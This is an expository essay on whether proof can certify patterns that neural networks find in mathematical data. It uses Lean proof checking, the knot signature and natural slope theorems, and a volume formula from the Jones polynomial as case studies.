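# Whether Proof Can Validate a Machine-Found Pattern Beyond Existing Mathematical Vocabulary

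## What a proof certifies and how a learned pattern becomes a theorem

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) dates mathematicians' use of machine learning from about 2016. Among other things, they use it to search large tables of computed examples for regularities that nobody has noticed. A neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights, can learn to predict one column of such a table from the others with high accuracy, even though nobody knows what rule it follows. Mathematicians normally use proof to settle whether a regularity holds in general, but it is less clear whether proof can settle this for a pattern that no existing mathematical term describes. The answer depends on what a proof certifies and on one step between the trained network and the theorem.

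### Statements, proofs and proof checkers

A mathematical statement is a sentence that is either true or false. A conjecture is a statement that someone suspects is true but has not proved. For example, consider the statement that if n is an even whole number, then m × n is even for every whole number m. The proof starts from the definition of "even", which says that n = 2k for some whole number k. Then m × n = m × 2k = 2 × (m × k). Since m × k is a whole number, m × n is twice a whole number, so it is even.

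The argument relies on the unstated fact that the numbers in a multiplication can be reordered. A sceptic could demand a proof of that fact, and then a proof of whatever the new proof relies on. These demands stop at the axioms, a short list of statements that mathematicians accept without proof. A statement with a proof is a theorem, and a theorem used to prove another, such as the one about reordering, is a lemma.

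Published proofs skip most of this descent to the axioms, but a formal proof, as *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) defines it, includes every step. Few people would write one unaided, so mathematicians use a proof checker, a program that mechanically verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language. The most popular is Lean, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), and its shared library of definitions and theorems, Mathlib, has more than two million lines. The tutorial *Mathematics in Lean* contains the even-number example in a form that Lean can check, with the hypothesis n = 2 * k, the equation m * n = 2 * (m * k), and, next to the equation, the name of the reordering lemma that justifies it.

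Lean keeps a statement separate from its proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, shows two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the coded statement is false. The statement still compiles, although no proof of it will. A misstatement that happened to be true would be harder to catch, because it could have a valid proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* likewise explains that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement someone meant. Such mismatches also occur in practice. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code,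 the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

So a proof establishes its final statement and the lemmas leading to it, exactly as written. It does not show that the statement is important. It follows in one step from the example above that 48,316 × 17 is even, and a checker will accept that theorem as readily as Fermat's Last Theorem. How anyone found the result does not matter either. In *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*, the philosopher Eamon Duede illustrates this by summing the numbers from 1 to 100 in three ways: pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99, and so on; fitting two triangles of dots into a rectangle; and having a computer add the numbers one at a time. The methods differ greatly in ingenuity but all give 5,050. On his account, a problem is worth solving because experts in the field recognise it as significant.

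Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) make a stronger claim about the limits of proof in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*. They argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to do what mathematicians want from proofs, and that merely generating correct proofs contributes nothing by itself. People who build formal libraries agree with at least part of this. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, describe OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. A Lean check left little doubt that the solution is correct, but the written proof is mostly incomprehensible, so its readers learned little more than that the statement is true.

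### From a table of examples to a theorem

Mathematicians have long looked for patterns in data; Gauss worked from hand-computed tables of primes. Davies, Veličković and colleagues set out the standard way to do this with neural networks in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), a collaboration between the company DeepMind and university mathematicians. They illustrate the method with a toy problem that has a well-known answer, which is how the number of faces of a convex polyhedron (a solid with flat faces and no dents) depends on its other measurements.

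The mathematician begins by guessing that some relation exists and computes a table. Each row describes a polyhedron z by four inputs, X(z), and one target, Y(z). The inputs are its number of vertices, number of edges, volume and surface area, and the target is its number of faces. A cube of side 1 has inputs (8, 12, 1, 6) and target 6. Training then adjusts a network's weights until the function it computes, f̂, comes close to the target across the table. If f̂ also beats chance on polyhedra outside the training data, a relation probably exists. At this stage the mathematician has only a learned pattern, a numerical function held in the weights, which anyone can evaluate on a new polyhedron but nobody can read off as a sentence.

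The next step is attribution, which estimates which inputs a trained network relies on most for its predictions. Davies and colleagues use a form of it called gradient saliency, which takes the derivative of the network's output with respect to each input. The derivative for edges, for example, measures how much the predicted number of faces changes when the number of edges changes slightly. For a network that had learned the polyhedron relation perfectly, the four derivatives would be −1 for vertices, +1 for edges, and 0 for volume and surface area.

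A person looks at those numbers, drops the last two columns and conjectures that for every convex polyhedron, the number of faces equals the number of edges minus the number of vertices, plus 2. This holds for the cube, since 12 − 8 + 2 = 6. The next steps are to look for counterexamples, revise the conjecture if any turn up, perhaps retrain the model, and finally write a proof. This conjecture is Euler's formula, which has already been proved. The group used the same process to reach a new theorem about the signature of a knot. The signature is an invariant, a quantity attached to a mathematical object that does not depend on how one draws or presents the object.

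Proof applies only after a person has turned the numbers into a written conjecture, and the dispute over proof as a validator is about this step. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes it as a "creative leap from pattern to conjecture" that depends heavily on the mathematician's skill. For polyhedra the step is tiny, because the table already had columns for vertices, edges and faces before training began, and the relation among them is a simple sum. Attribution cannot add a missing column. It ranks only the inputs somebody chose to include, and it generally does not show how they combine.

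*Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists several tools that help turn a learned pattern into a conjecture, including symbolic regression, which distils a trained network into a formula. The formula can use only symbols that somebody gave the program. *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (Asvin G., 2025) distinguishes implicit concepts from explicit ones. An implicit concept changes which options a solver tries first but leaves the language unchanged, as with the move preferences the Go program AlphaGo acquires in training. An explicit concept adds to the language, as Euler did when he named the number of bridges meeting at a landmass and so replaced a search for routes through Königsberg with a count. The distinction fits learned patterns only loosely, because they are not quite preferences among moves, but they are closer to implicit concepts, and a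 conjecture has to be explicit.

A conjecture no longer needs a human author. In *PatternMiner* (Zeng, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a language-model agent chooses the prediction task, computes the data, trains small models, interprets them, writes the conjecture, looks for counterexamples and attempts the proof. One investigation concerned Kronecker coefficients, which are whole numbers attached to triples of partitions (a partition is a way of splitting a number n into a sum). Models trained to predict when the coefficient is zero relied mainly on the largest part of each partition. From this the agent recovered a known condition. When the coefficient is not zero, subtracting each partition's largest part from n gives three numbers, none of which exceeds the sum of the other two. The agent also tried the analogous condition on the two largest parts, but counterexamples disproved it.

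Four of the five investigations gave results that Zeng and colleagues could not find in the literature. In one of them, the researchers had to intervene at what they call a decisive point. The agent was collecting examples that needed five, then six, then seven dimensions to detect, and they redirected it towards a construction valid for every n from 5 upwards. It would be rash to infer a limit on agents from this single episode. Even if an agent took this step without help, it would still have to state a claim before it could prove anything.

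### Why proof looks free of human bias

People can also judge a machine-found pattern by the network's accuracy or by whether experts find the pattern natural. Accuracy gives evidence about cases like those the network was given, and experts may reject a correct pattern because it looks strange to them. A proof checker takes in only a statement and a proof, so its result doesn't depend on the identity or reputation of whoever found them.

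In November 2026 Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recounts how mathematicians rushed to check it with a program he had just created. They did not need to trust the AI or find its way of thinking congenial, but they did need to trust the checker. Lean's checker relies on a kernel, a small component through which every proof must pass, and AI systems found bugs in it during 2026. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Lean responded by adding four independent kernels, one of which comes with a proof of its own consistency. That proof assumes that a version of set theory is consistent. Checking a proof this way still requires trust, but only in a few components that anyone can examine.

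Human preference still shapes the process before a proof is checked. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematician can steer towards conjectures that "seem interesting", plausible and suggestive of a proof strategy. Weatherall and Wolfson also find human preference in the rules, because logicians built and tuned formal systems so that existing ways of arguing would be formalisable. But given a statement and agreed rules, whether a step follows does not depend on how anyone feels about the conclusion.

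### Opaque discovery and transparent checking

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that in many cases a network's opacity does not undermine the results it helps produce. He relies on a distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, in which people come up with ideas, and the context of justification, in which they give reasons for accepting them. Opacity is a problem when someone treats the network's output as a finding, because the reasons for the finding would then lie in weights that nobody can interpret. It is harmless when the output only directs attention. In the knot case, the network made a relation plausible and attribution pointed to a few inputs. Mathematicians then formulated a theorem whose proof refers to neither the network nor the attribution.

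Duede considers the objection that attribution is itself interpretation, so the opacity mattered after all. He replies that attribution ranks the inputs, which were readable from the start, and that a patient researcher could have found the important ones by trying combinations. The reply works for justification. It also shows that the proof justifies the mathematicians' own conjecture, which Duede writes f*, and not f̂. His second case, from seismology, makes this plainer. A network predicted the locations of aftershocks much better than existing theory, and researchers then found three physical quantities that accounted for nearly all the variation in its predictions. None of the three was among its inputs or outputs. Duede holds that it does not matter whether the network represents them, because the revised theory is what needs justifying.

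In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2025), Duede and Kevin Davey consider machines that supply the proof as well. They ask whether a computer's output can give a priori knowledge, which is knowledge justified without relying on observation or experiment. They start with the four colour theorem, that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Appel and Haken proved it in the 1970s with a computer that worked through 1,834 cases, too many to check by hand. Some philosophers concluded that the theorem was known only empirically, by trusting a piece of equipment. Duede and Davey disagree, siding with the philosopher Tyler Burge. They argue that Appel and Haken understood the program's reasoning at every stage, so relying on it resembles relying on one's memory of having proved a lemma.

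A neural network fails that test. Even if a network had never misclassified a graph, its report that all 1,834 cases are colourable would be only strong inductive evidence. Duede and Davey's 2024 preprint, again following Burge, compares such a network to a genius whose reasoning nobody can follow. A long record of being right is a reason to believe the genius, but it does not amount to mathematical knowledge.

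Duede and Davey's remedy is to demand a stored proof. An opaque machine outputs a claim X together with a proof broken into elementary steps, which may be far too long for a person to read. A transparent checker then examines the proof. People understand how this checker works, so at any moment they could say which inference it is examining and under which rule. If it reports no errors, they know a priori that a correct proof of X exists, and therefore that X is true. Duede and Davey treat this entitlement as defeasible, meaning that it lapses when there is reason to think the checker is faulty, so the kernel bugs of 2026 do not refute their argument. The bugs do show that it is hard for real software to be as transparent as the argument requires.

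Both arguments assume there is already a statement to check. Duede's justification begins once somebody has formulated f*. Duede and Davey's begins with a machine that outputs X, and even their imaginary graph classifier answers a question that people had already put into words. A network that returns 6.02 for the number of faces of a cube has not produced a statement that a checker could verify.

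The "existing vocabulary" of mathematics can mean three different things. The foundational vocabulary consists of the few undefined terms and logical symbols of a formal system, from which all its other terms are built. It does not include "even", which has to be defined. The published vocabulary consists of the concepts that the mathematical literature has already defined and named. *Anatomy of a Formal Proof* (Avigad, Commelin and colleagues, 2024) reports that Mathlib held more than 80,000 of these. The grasped vocabulary consists of the concepts that some living person understands well enough to use.

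## Two patterns found in knot data, one proved and one not

In two well-documented cases, a neural network found a strong pattern in a table of knot invariants. Mathematicians turned one pattern into theorems, while physicists turned the other into a short, accurate formula that has not led to a theorem. The inputs and target in both tables already had published names, so missing names for the data cannot explain why only one pattern led to theorems.

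### Knots, signature, volume and cusp

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, like a tangled string with no loose ends. Two knots count as the same if someone could deform one into the other without cutting it or passing it through itself. A drawing of a knot has crossings, where one strand passes over another. Because the same knot has infinitely many drawings, knot theorists compare knots by their invariants, which are properties that don't depend on the drawing. The figure-eight knot, which cannot be drawn with fewer than four crossings, is a convenient example for all the invariants below.

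In the talk slides *Using machine learning to formulate mathematical conjectures*, Lackenby (2023) divides knot theory into three quite distinct subfields: hyperbolic geometry, gauge and Floer theory (which has links to four dimensions), and quantum topology. Each has its own invariants, and connections between them are rare and valuable. Both cases in this section are attempts to find such a connection.

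The signature belongs to the four-dimensional side of knot theory. One computes it by choosing a two-sided surface whose edge is the knot, picking a basic set of loops on the surface, and recording in a symmetric matrix how often these loops wind around one another. The signature σ(K) of a knot K is the number of positive eigenvalues of the matrix minus the number of negative ones. For the figure-eight knot, one such matrix has rows (2, −1) and (−1, −2). Its eigenvalues are √5 and −√5, so the signature is 0. Another surface would give another matrix but the same signature. Murasugi proved in 1965 that any surface in four-dimensional half-space with the knot as its edge has at least |σ(K)|/2 holes.

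Hyperbolic volume comes from the space around the knot, called its complement. Thurston proved that the complement has a geometry of constant curvature −1 unless the knot is a torus knot (one that lies on the surface of a doughnut) or a satellite knot (one that follows the path of another knot). A theorem of Mostow shows that the complement has only one such geometry, so every measurement of that geometry is an invariant of the knot, including the total volume vol(K), which is finite. The figure-eight knot has volume 2.0299, the smallest of any hyperbolic knot.

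The cusp is the part of the complement closest to the missing knot. In the hyperbolic geometry, it is an infinitely long tube that keeps getting thinner. When the cusp is enlarged until it touches itself, its boundary is a torus with a flat geometry, which can be cut open into a parallelogram. One side of the parallelogram is the longitude, which runs once along the knot, and the other is the meridian, which goes once around it. If the longitude is placed along the real axis of the complex plane, its length is a positive real number λ and the meridian is a complex number μ. The three real numbers λ, Re(μ) and Im(μ) then describe the whole shape, where Re and Im are the real and imaginary parts.

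### Predicting the signature from the geometry

Davies and colleagues guessed that the geometry of a knot might predict some algebraic invariant. They picked the signature because it is a whole number and software can compute it easily even for large knots. According to Lackenby, one of the group, they assembled 2.7 million hyperbolic knots, 1.7 million from a census of knots with up to 16 crossings and a million random ones with up to 80. They trained a network with three layers of 300 units to choose the signature from a list of possible values, given measurements such as the volume, λ, μ and the lengths of short closed curves.

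On knots outside the training data, the network predicted the signature correctly 78% of the time, against a baseline of 25%, and was never off by more than 2. A knot's signature is always even, so each wrong prediction was the next possible value above or below the correct one.

For attribution, the group averaged the size of the derivative of the network's error with respect to each input. The inputs λ, Re(μ) and Im(μ) stood out. A large derivative shows only that the network is sensitive to an input, so the group also trained a new network on those three inputs alone, and it did as well as the original.

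The next step was to say how the three numbers combine. A plot of signature against Re(μ), coloured by λ, showed that the signature and Re(μ) usually have the same sign, but the relation was not a straight line. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The Signature and Cusp Geometry of Hyperbolic Knots*, describe how this led them to define a new invariant, the natural slope:

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ) = λ Re(μ) / |μ|²

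The slope measures how far the parallelogram leans. A straight path that leaves a meridian at a right angle runs along the knot and eventually meets the meridian again, usually at a different point. By then it has covered one longitude minus some number s of meridians, and s is the slope. If the parallelogram is a rectangle, s is 0.

For the figure-eight knot, λ = 2√3 and μ = i. Then λ/μ = −2√3 i, which has real part 0, so the slope is 0, and so is twice the signature. This agreement is no evidence for a pattern, however. Reflecting a knot in a mirror flips the sign of both quantities, and the figure-eight knot is the same as its mirror image, so both have to be 0. Two knots from the paper are more informative:

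| Knot | λ | μ | Slope | Twice the signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure-eight | 3.4641 | i | 0 | 0 |
| Stevedore knot (6₁) | 3.9279 | 0.7237 + 1.0160i | 1.83 | 0 |
| 12a52 | 27.7228 | −1.2838 + 0.5145i | −18.61 | −16 |

For the stevedore knot, the slope is 3.9279 × 0.7237 / (0.7237² + 1.0160²) ≈ 1.83. The slope in each row is close to twice the signature, but it is exactly twice only where symmetry forces it to be.

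Davies and colleagues then fitted a straight-line model that predicted the signature from the slope alone. It also scored 78%, so judging by test accuracy, one short formula could replace the network. The formula uses a new name, "natural slope", for a quantity that can be written in existing terms as Re(λ/μ).

### The first conjecture and the knots that refute it

The group's first conjecture about all hyperbolic knots was that there are constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for every hyperbolic knot K,

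|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂

The conjecture includes the volume to allow for complexity, since the two sides can differ more for a more complicated knot. In the talk abstract *The Signature and Natural Slope of Hyperbolic Knots*, Lackenby recounts that the group verified the conjecture in millions of cases and then disproved it.

The counterexamples are highly twisted knots. The construction starts with a suitable hyperbolic knot and a circle C that surrounds three of its strands, all running in the same direction. Twisting these strands together through q full turns where they pass through C produces a new knot. Another theorem of Thurston's shows that as q grows, the complement of the twisted knot approaches the complement of the original knot and C together, so its volume never exceeds a fixed limit.

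The flat torus around the knot settles towards a fixed shape too. But each full twist changes the longitude on that torus by 3² = 9 meridians, so after q twists the slope is about −9q, while twice the signature is only about −8q. The gap between them grows by about 1 per twist while the volume hardly changes, so no choice of c₁ and c₂ can work. With two strands instead of three, both quantities would change by −4 per twist and the gap would stay within a fixed limit. The gap grows this way only when C links the knot an odd number of times.

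Davies and colleagues had also conjectured from the original plot that whenever the signature is larger than the square root of the volume, it has the same sign as Re(μ). They disproved this with the same construction, taking a knot with one circle around two strands and another around three, and twisting by 17q turns at one and −8q turns at the other. The slope is then about 4q and the signature about −2q. Since Re(μ) always has the same sign as the slope, the conjecture fails once q is large.

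Millions of examples had not exposed the problem because such knots are rare in a census or a random sample. Davies and colleagues had to build about 36,000 knots specifically to break the conjecture. Lackenby lists this among the difficulties with the method, noting that machine learning "tends to ignore outliers". A network is trained to minimise its average error, which barely rises if it gets a rare family wrong, but one knot from that family can refute a claim about all knots. The network's measured accuracy still stood, because it had only ever been measured on typical knots. The mathematicians had extended the pattern to all knots in their conjecture, and that extension was false.

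Lackenby's list has two other entries. The first is that finding a formula for the learned function "currently requires human input". That was fair in 2023 but is now out of date, because the agent built by Zeng and colleagues writes its own conjectures. The second is what to do when the inputs are not real numbers. Lackenby's collaboration had already made some progress on this by training on graphs, which led it to the hypercube decompositions of representation theory.

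### Two theorems with corrections

The group replaced the false conjecture with two theorems, each of which deals with the twisted knots in its own way.

One theorem uses the injectivity radius, inj(K). This is the largest radius r for which a ball of radius r around any point outside the cusp fits into the complement without overlapping itself. It is small when the complement contains a very short closed loop. Davies and colleagues proved that there is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot K,

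|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c vol(K) / inj(K)³

In the twisted family, the short loop forms where C used to be. As q grows, the loop shrinks, inj(K) shrinks with it, and the right-hand side grows enough for the inequality to hold.

The proof uses a theorem that Gordon and Litherland published in 1978 to compute a knot's signature from any surface whose edge is the knot, even a one-sided surface like a Möbius band. The knot's signature equals the signature of a matrix for that surface plus half a number n, which records how the surface winds around the knot along its edge. Davies and colleagues choose a surface for which n is the even number closest to the slope. Then 2σ(K) − n is twice the signature of the matrix, which cannot be larger than twice the number of rows. So it is enough to find such a surface with a small matrix.

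To do this, they cut the complement into tetrahedra and run the surface through each tetrahedron at most once. The corners of the tetrahedra are points spaced at distances proportional to inj(K). Each point is surrounded by a ball that overlaps no other point's ball and has volume proportional to inj(K)³, so the number of points is at most a constant times vol(K)/inj(K)³, which gives the right-hand side of the theorem.

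The theorem is much weaker than the pattern in the data. The largest c required by any knot the group computed was 0.234, and the group conjectures that 0.3 is always enough. The proof's estimates allow for tens of millions of tetrahedra at each point and, when inj(K) is 1, thousands of points per unit of volume. Multiplying these estimates gives a c of roughly a trillion, which is too large for the inequality to narrow down the signature of any knot in the training data. The theorem does limit how fast the gap can grow for every hyperbolic knot, including kinds that nobody has sampled.

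The other theorem does without the injectivity radius and corrects the slope instead. It uses closed geodesics, which are closed curves that no small adjustment can shorten. For each geodesic that is shorter than a fixed threshold and links the knot an odd number of times, the geometry near it determines a pair of whole numbers (p, q), with p even and q odd. These give a correction κ(p, q). The theorem is that σ(K) and

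slope(K)/2 − (the sum of the corrections κ)

differ by at most a constant times vol(K). The idea of the first conjecture, an error proportional to volume, therefore survives once someone has adjusted the slope for these geodesics.

The corrections come from torus knots. The signature of the torus knot with parameters p and q is roughly −pq/2, and κ(p, q) is −pq/2 minus the signature. For the trefoil knot, p = 2 and q = 3, so −pq/2 is −3. The signature is −2, so κ is −1. In the three-strand family with q twists, half the slope is about −4.5q and the signature is about −4q. The correction from the short geodesic near C accounts for the q/2 difference.

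After presenting the theorems, Lackenby returns to the attribution chart under the heading "The machine knew all along!" The fourth and fifth most important inputs on the chart were the injectivity radius and the short geodesics, the quantities that the theorems needed. This suggests that the group could have looked further down the list sooner, but the network trained on λ and μ alone was just as accurate, so the fourth and fifth inputs can have added very little on typical knots. The group also learned from the counterexamples and the proofs, not from the chart, that the injectivity radius should enter as an inverse cube and that only geodesics with odd linking number matter.

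The theorems also had consequences that nobody had trained a network to find. In Dehn surgery, a topologist removes a tube around a knot and glues it back in a different way, specified by a fraction. The result is hyperbolic for nearly all fractions, and the theorem implies that the exceptions lie in an interval around −2σ(K). The (−2, 3, 7)-pretzel knot has signature −8 and slope about −18.2, and apart from the trivial gluing its exceptional fractions all lie between 16 and 20. Davies and colleagues write that nobody seems to have noticed this correlation before. They also obtain a lower bound on the number of holes in a four-dimensional surface using only hyperbolic measurements, which also seems to be new.

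They did not prove the statement closest to what the network had learned. They conjecture that for random knots the gap |2σ(K) − slope(K)| is at most b√vol(K) + c, for some constants b and c, with probability tending to 1 as the number of crossings grows. The square root is plausible because, if the signs of a matrix's eigenvalues behaved like independent coin tosses, their sum would typically grow like the square root of the number of rows. Like the training data, the conjecture concerns typical knots. It allows for rare exceptions, so the twisted knots do not refute it. For large volumes, its bound is much tighter than that of either theorem.

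### Predicting volume from the Jones polynomial

The Jones polynomial is the best-known invariant in quantum topology. To compute it from a drawing, replace each crossing by the two ways of reconnecting its strands without a crossing, and add up the results with certain weights. The outcome is a sum of powers of a variable q, some of them negative, with whole-number coefficients. For the figure-eight knot it is

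J(q) = q⁻² − q⁻¹ + 1 − q + q²

Mathematicians already suspected that the Jones polynomial was connected to hyperbolic volume. It is the N = 2 member of an infinite family, the coloured Jones polynomials J_N. According to the volume conjecture, 2π log|J_N(e^(2πi/N))| / N tends to the hyperbolic volume as N grows. The conjecture was still an active research problem in April 2026, when Kakuta (2026) investigated related limits for the figure-eight knot in *On the volume conjecture of the colored Jones invariants with arbitrary colors*. The conjecture concerns the limit and gives no reason to expect a good approximation from N = 2 alone. For the figure-eight knot, J(−1) = 5, so the expression at N = 2 is π log 5 ≈ 5.06, about two and a half times the true volume.

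In *Deep Learning the Hyperbolic Volume of a Knot*, Jejjala, Kar and Parrikar (2019) tested whether a neural network could predict a knot's hyperbolic volume from its ordinary Jones polynomial. They used 313,209 knots with up to 15 crossings and described each polynomial by 18 numbers: its lowest and highest powers and up to 16 coefficients. A network with two layers of 100 units, trained on a tenth of the knots, predicted the volumes of the rest with an average error of about 2.4%. Training took less than three minutes on a laptop. Even when trained on a few hundred knots, the network beat the best earlier method, which had an average error of 4.67% and used a more refined invariant that is harder to compute.

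The network could hardly have done better, because the Jones polynomial does not determine the volume. The figure-eight knot and a knot called K11n19 have the same polynomial but different volumes. When knots in the data share a polynomial, their volumes differ by 2.83% on average, about the size of the network's error. Jejjala and colleagues suggest that the volume may be a function of the polynomial plus small corrections from other invariants.

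A network trained only on the quarter of the knots with the smallest volumes underestimated the volumes of the others, with an average error of 12.8%. Adding a few large-volume knots to the training data fixed this. So the network trained only on small volumes had not learned a rule that held for larger ones.

Craven, Jejjala and Kar (2020), in *Disentangling a Deep Learned Volume Formula*, set out to discover what the network was doing. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, a form of attribution that traces a network's output back through its layers to the inputs. It led them to a formula that evaluates the polynomial at a single complex number:

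V(K) = 6.20 log(|J(e^(3πi/4))| + 6.77) − 0.94

The formula's average error on 1.7 million knots is 2.86%, nearly as low as that of the network, which has more than 10,000 adjustable weights. Anyone can read the formula, and every symbol in it was in use long before 2019. Craven and colleagues are careful to call it numerical, and they have no sharp bounds on its error.

The figure-eight knot shows why those bounds matter. Its value of J(e^(3πi/4)) is 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41, so the formula gives a volume of about 12.8, but the true volume is 2.03. The formula can never give less than about 10.9, because the absolute value inside the logarithm is never negative. Yet infinitely many hyperbolic knots have smaller volumes. The twist knots, for example, all have volumes below 3.67. Knots with such small volumes make up a tiny share of the 1.7 million, so they barely affect the average.

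### Why the volume formula has not become a conjecture

Lackenby says of this work that the Jones polynomial seems to encode information about the volume, but that "it seems hard to encapsulate this into a conjecture." The numbers above show why the obvious attempts fail. No exact equation can give the volume from the polynomial, because knots with the same polynomial can have different volumes. The formula is not within 3% for every knot, since the figure-eight knot is a counterexample. A computer can prove that the average error over a particular table of 1.7 million knots is 2.86% by working through the table, but this implies nothing about knots outside it.

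Two kinds of statement remain possible. One would bound the error for every knot by some other invariant, as the injectivity radius does for the signature, but nobody has proposed a suitable invariant. The other would concern random knots. It would have to define "random" and then control the Jones polynomial of a typical large knot. Even for the signature, the corresponding statement is still a conjecture. Craven and colleagues did use their findings to formulate an alternative version of the volume conjecture, but that conjecture concerns the coloured Jones polynomials, not whether one value of the ordinary polynomial is nearly enough to determine the volume.

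*Colored Jones Polynomials and the Volume Conjecture* (2025) repeats the earlier experiment with the next polynomial in the family, N = 3, and reduces the network's average error to below 1%. It also gives a new formula that again uses a single evaluation. The lower error supports the idea that much of the original error came from information missing from the ordinary polynomial. These results, like the earlier ones, are numerical. In *Narrowing the Gap Between Combinatorial and Hyperbolic Knot Invariants via Deep Learning*, Grünbaum (2022) argues that a low error on unseen knots is the same type of evidence as a visible trend in a scatter plot, and that it can suggest research questions but is not a theorem.

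Dasbach and Lin's "volumish" theorem of 2007 had already linked the two invariants, giving upper and lower bounds on the volume in terms of certain coefficients of the Jones polynomial. It covers only alternating knots, in which the strand passes alternately over and under. When Jejjala and colleagues predicted volumes by picking a random number between the two bounds, the errors were very large. No theorem supports the formula that predicts volume well.

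### The two cases side by side

The two accuracy figures measure different things. The 78% is the share of knots whose signature the network predicted exactly. The 97.6% is 100% minus the average percentage error in the predicted volume.

| | Signature from geometry | Volume from the Jones polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| What the network could predict | The exact signature for 78% of unseen knots, with no error above 2 | The volume, with an average error of about 2.4% |
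| What people put into words | Natural slope, Re(λ/μ), which is close to twice the signature and predicts it as well as the network did | A formula using one value of the polynomial, with an average error of 2.86% |
| What they claimed for every knot | An error of at most c₁ vol(K) + c₂, which is false; then two corrected versions | Nothing about the formula |
| What they proved | Both corrected versions, with constants far too large for prediction | Nothing about the formula; an older theorem gives loose bounds for alternating knots |
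| What they left open | A tighter bound for random knots | Any bound on the formula's error |

In both cases people found a short formula, in existing terms, that did about as well as the network. Neither formula was enough for a theorem by itself, and the first general claim about natural slope was false. The signature work got further because the group could trace its failures to a short geodesic with odd linking number, which all the counterexamples contained, and build that into a new statement. They also had Gordon and Litherland's theorem, which connects the signature to surfaces that hyperbolic geometry can control. Nobody has yet found a quantity that accounts for the volume formula's errors, and Craven and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully explain why the formula works so well.

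## The argument that proof reaches only what can already be named

In both knot cases, mathematicians had no statement to prove until someone wrote a formula in terms that knot theorists already used. A sceptic can generalise from this and argue that mathematicians will never be able to prove a pattern they have no words for.

### The argument in steps

1. A proof establishes the sentence it ends with, and nothing beyond the content of that sentence.
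2. Every term in a sentence is either undefined or short for an expression in earlier terms.
3. A learned pattern is a numerical function in a network's weights. It is not a sentence, so someone must put it into one before anyone can prove it.
4. People can put a pattern into a sentence only with concepts they already hold.
5. Therefore proof certifies at most the part of the pattern that people can express in concepts they already hold, and the rest stays uncertified.

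This numbered version is a reconstruction. The authors who come closest to it assert some of the steps but draw different conclusions.

Yang-Hui He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, describes training a network on Calabi–Yau manifolds, the shapes that string theory uses for the extra dimensions of space. The network predicted their Hodge numbers, which are standard invariants, with over 90% accuracy, but its creator could not say what new theorem or idea it contained. The paper concludes, "Accuracy without interpretation is an oracle, and an oracle is not mathematics." It also describes the Birch Test, a half-joking standard named after the number theorist Bryan Birch, which requires a machine's discovery to be automatic, non-trivial and interpretable, where "interpretable" means concrete enough to state as a conjecture. The last requirement agrees with the first and third steps of the argument,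 but it does not forbid a conjecture in new terms.

Asvin G. comes closer to the fourth step, arguing that some problems need a computation that is "inexpressible in the current vocabulary". Suppose someone removes two diagonally opposite corners from a chessboard and asks whether dominoes can cover the other 62 squares. A person who thinks only about placing dominoes can try many arrangements and learn almost nothing. Colouring the squares shows that the dominoes cannot cover them. Each domino covers one square of each colour, but the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Asvin G. concludes that mathematicians create vocabulary while working on a problem, which is nearly the opposite of the sceptic's conclusion.

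Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) make a similar claim about AI in general in the title of their position paper, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and recommend inventing words for the machines' concepts. They want to understand and control language models, and do not discuss proof.

### What speaks for it

The best-known successes of machine learning in mathematics involve patterns that were easy to state once someone had spotted them. Ernest Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, observes that the knot-signature network, with about 200,000 parameters, only isolated a simple relation among four numbers. Another success is the discovery of "murmurations", unexpected oscillations in averages over large collections of elliptic curves. He, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Murmurations*,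 call the phenomenon new but say mathematicians can formulate it with established tools of number theory.

These examples are a biased sample. A pattern that nobody can state produces no theorem, and often no paper, so the successes cannot show what share of learned patterns people can state. A few reports do mention such patterns. Zeng and colleagues write that some of their trained models yielded patterns that "could not be resolved into a concise conjecture". Their tally of how conjectures arose lists 67 instances across five problems, but it has no row for patterns that led nowhere. An earlier review by Yang-Hui He, *A Triumvirate of AI Driven Theoretical Discovery* (2024), mentions machine-found patterns that fail the interpretability condition, including one, in data about groups, that kept deforming as the sample grew.

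The bias does not show that a lack of words kept these patterns from being proved. A pattern that changes shape with every new batch of data may not be a real regularity. Other patterns can be stated but are false. One problem Zeng and colleagues studied concerns sums that mix positive and negative terms but never come out negative. A natural explanation would match each negative term with a different positive one. A linear model learned such a matching from examples, but on new examples it matched more than one negative term with the same positive term. The researchers say the hardest part was turning a rule learned from finite data into a construction that always works.

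The sceptic can also point out that a pattern must be stated before anyone can prove or refute it. Davies and colleagues could refute their first conjecture about the signature because they had written it down. By contrast, Buzzard (2025), in *Mathematical reasoning and the computer*, describes a network that predicts with 93% accuracy whether a Hodge number exceeds 50. He calls this progress, but says one can argue that such a system produces no theorems, "just different ways of doing computations". If the network gets a manifold wrong, its measured accuracy falls slightly, but the error doesn't refute a general claim, because nobody has stated one.

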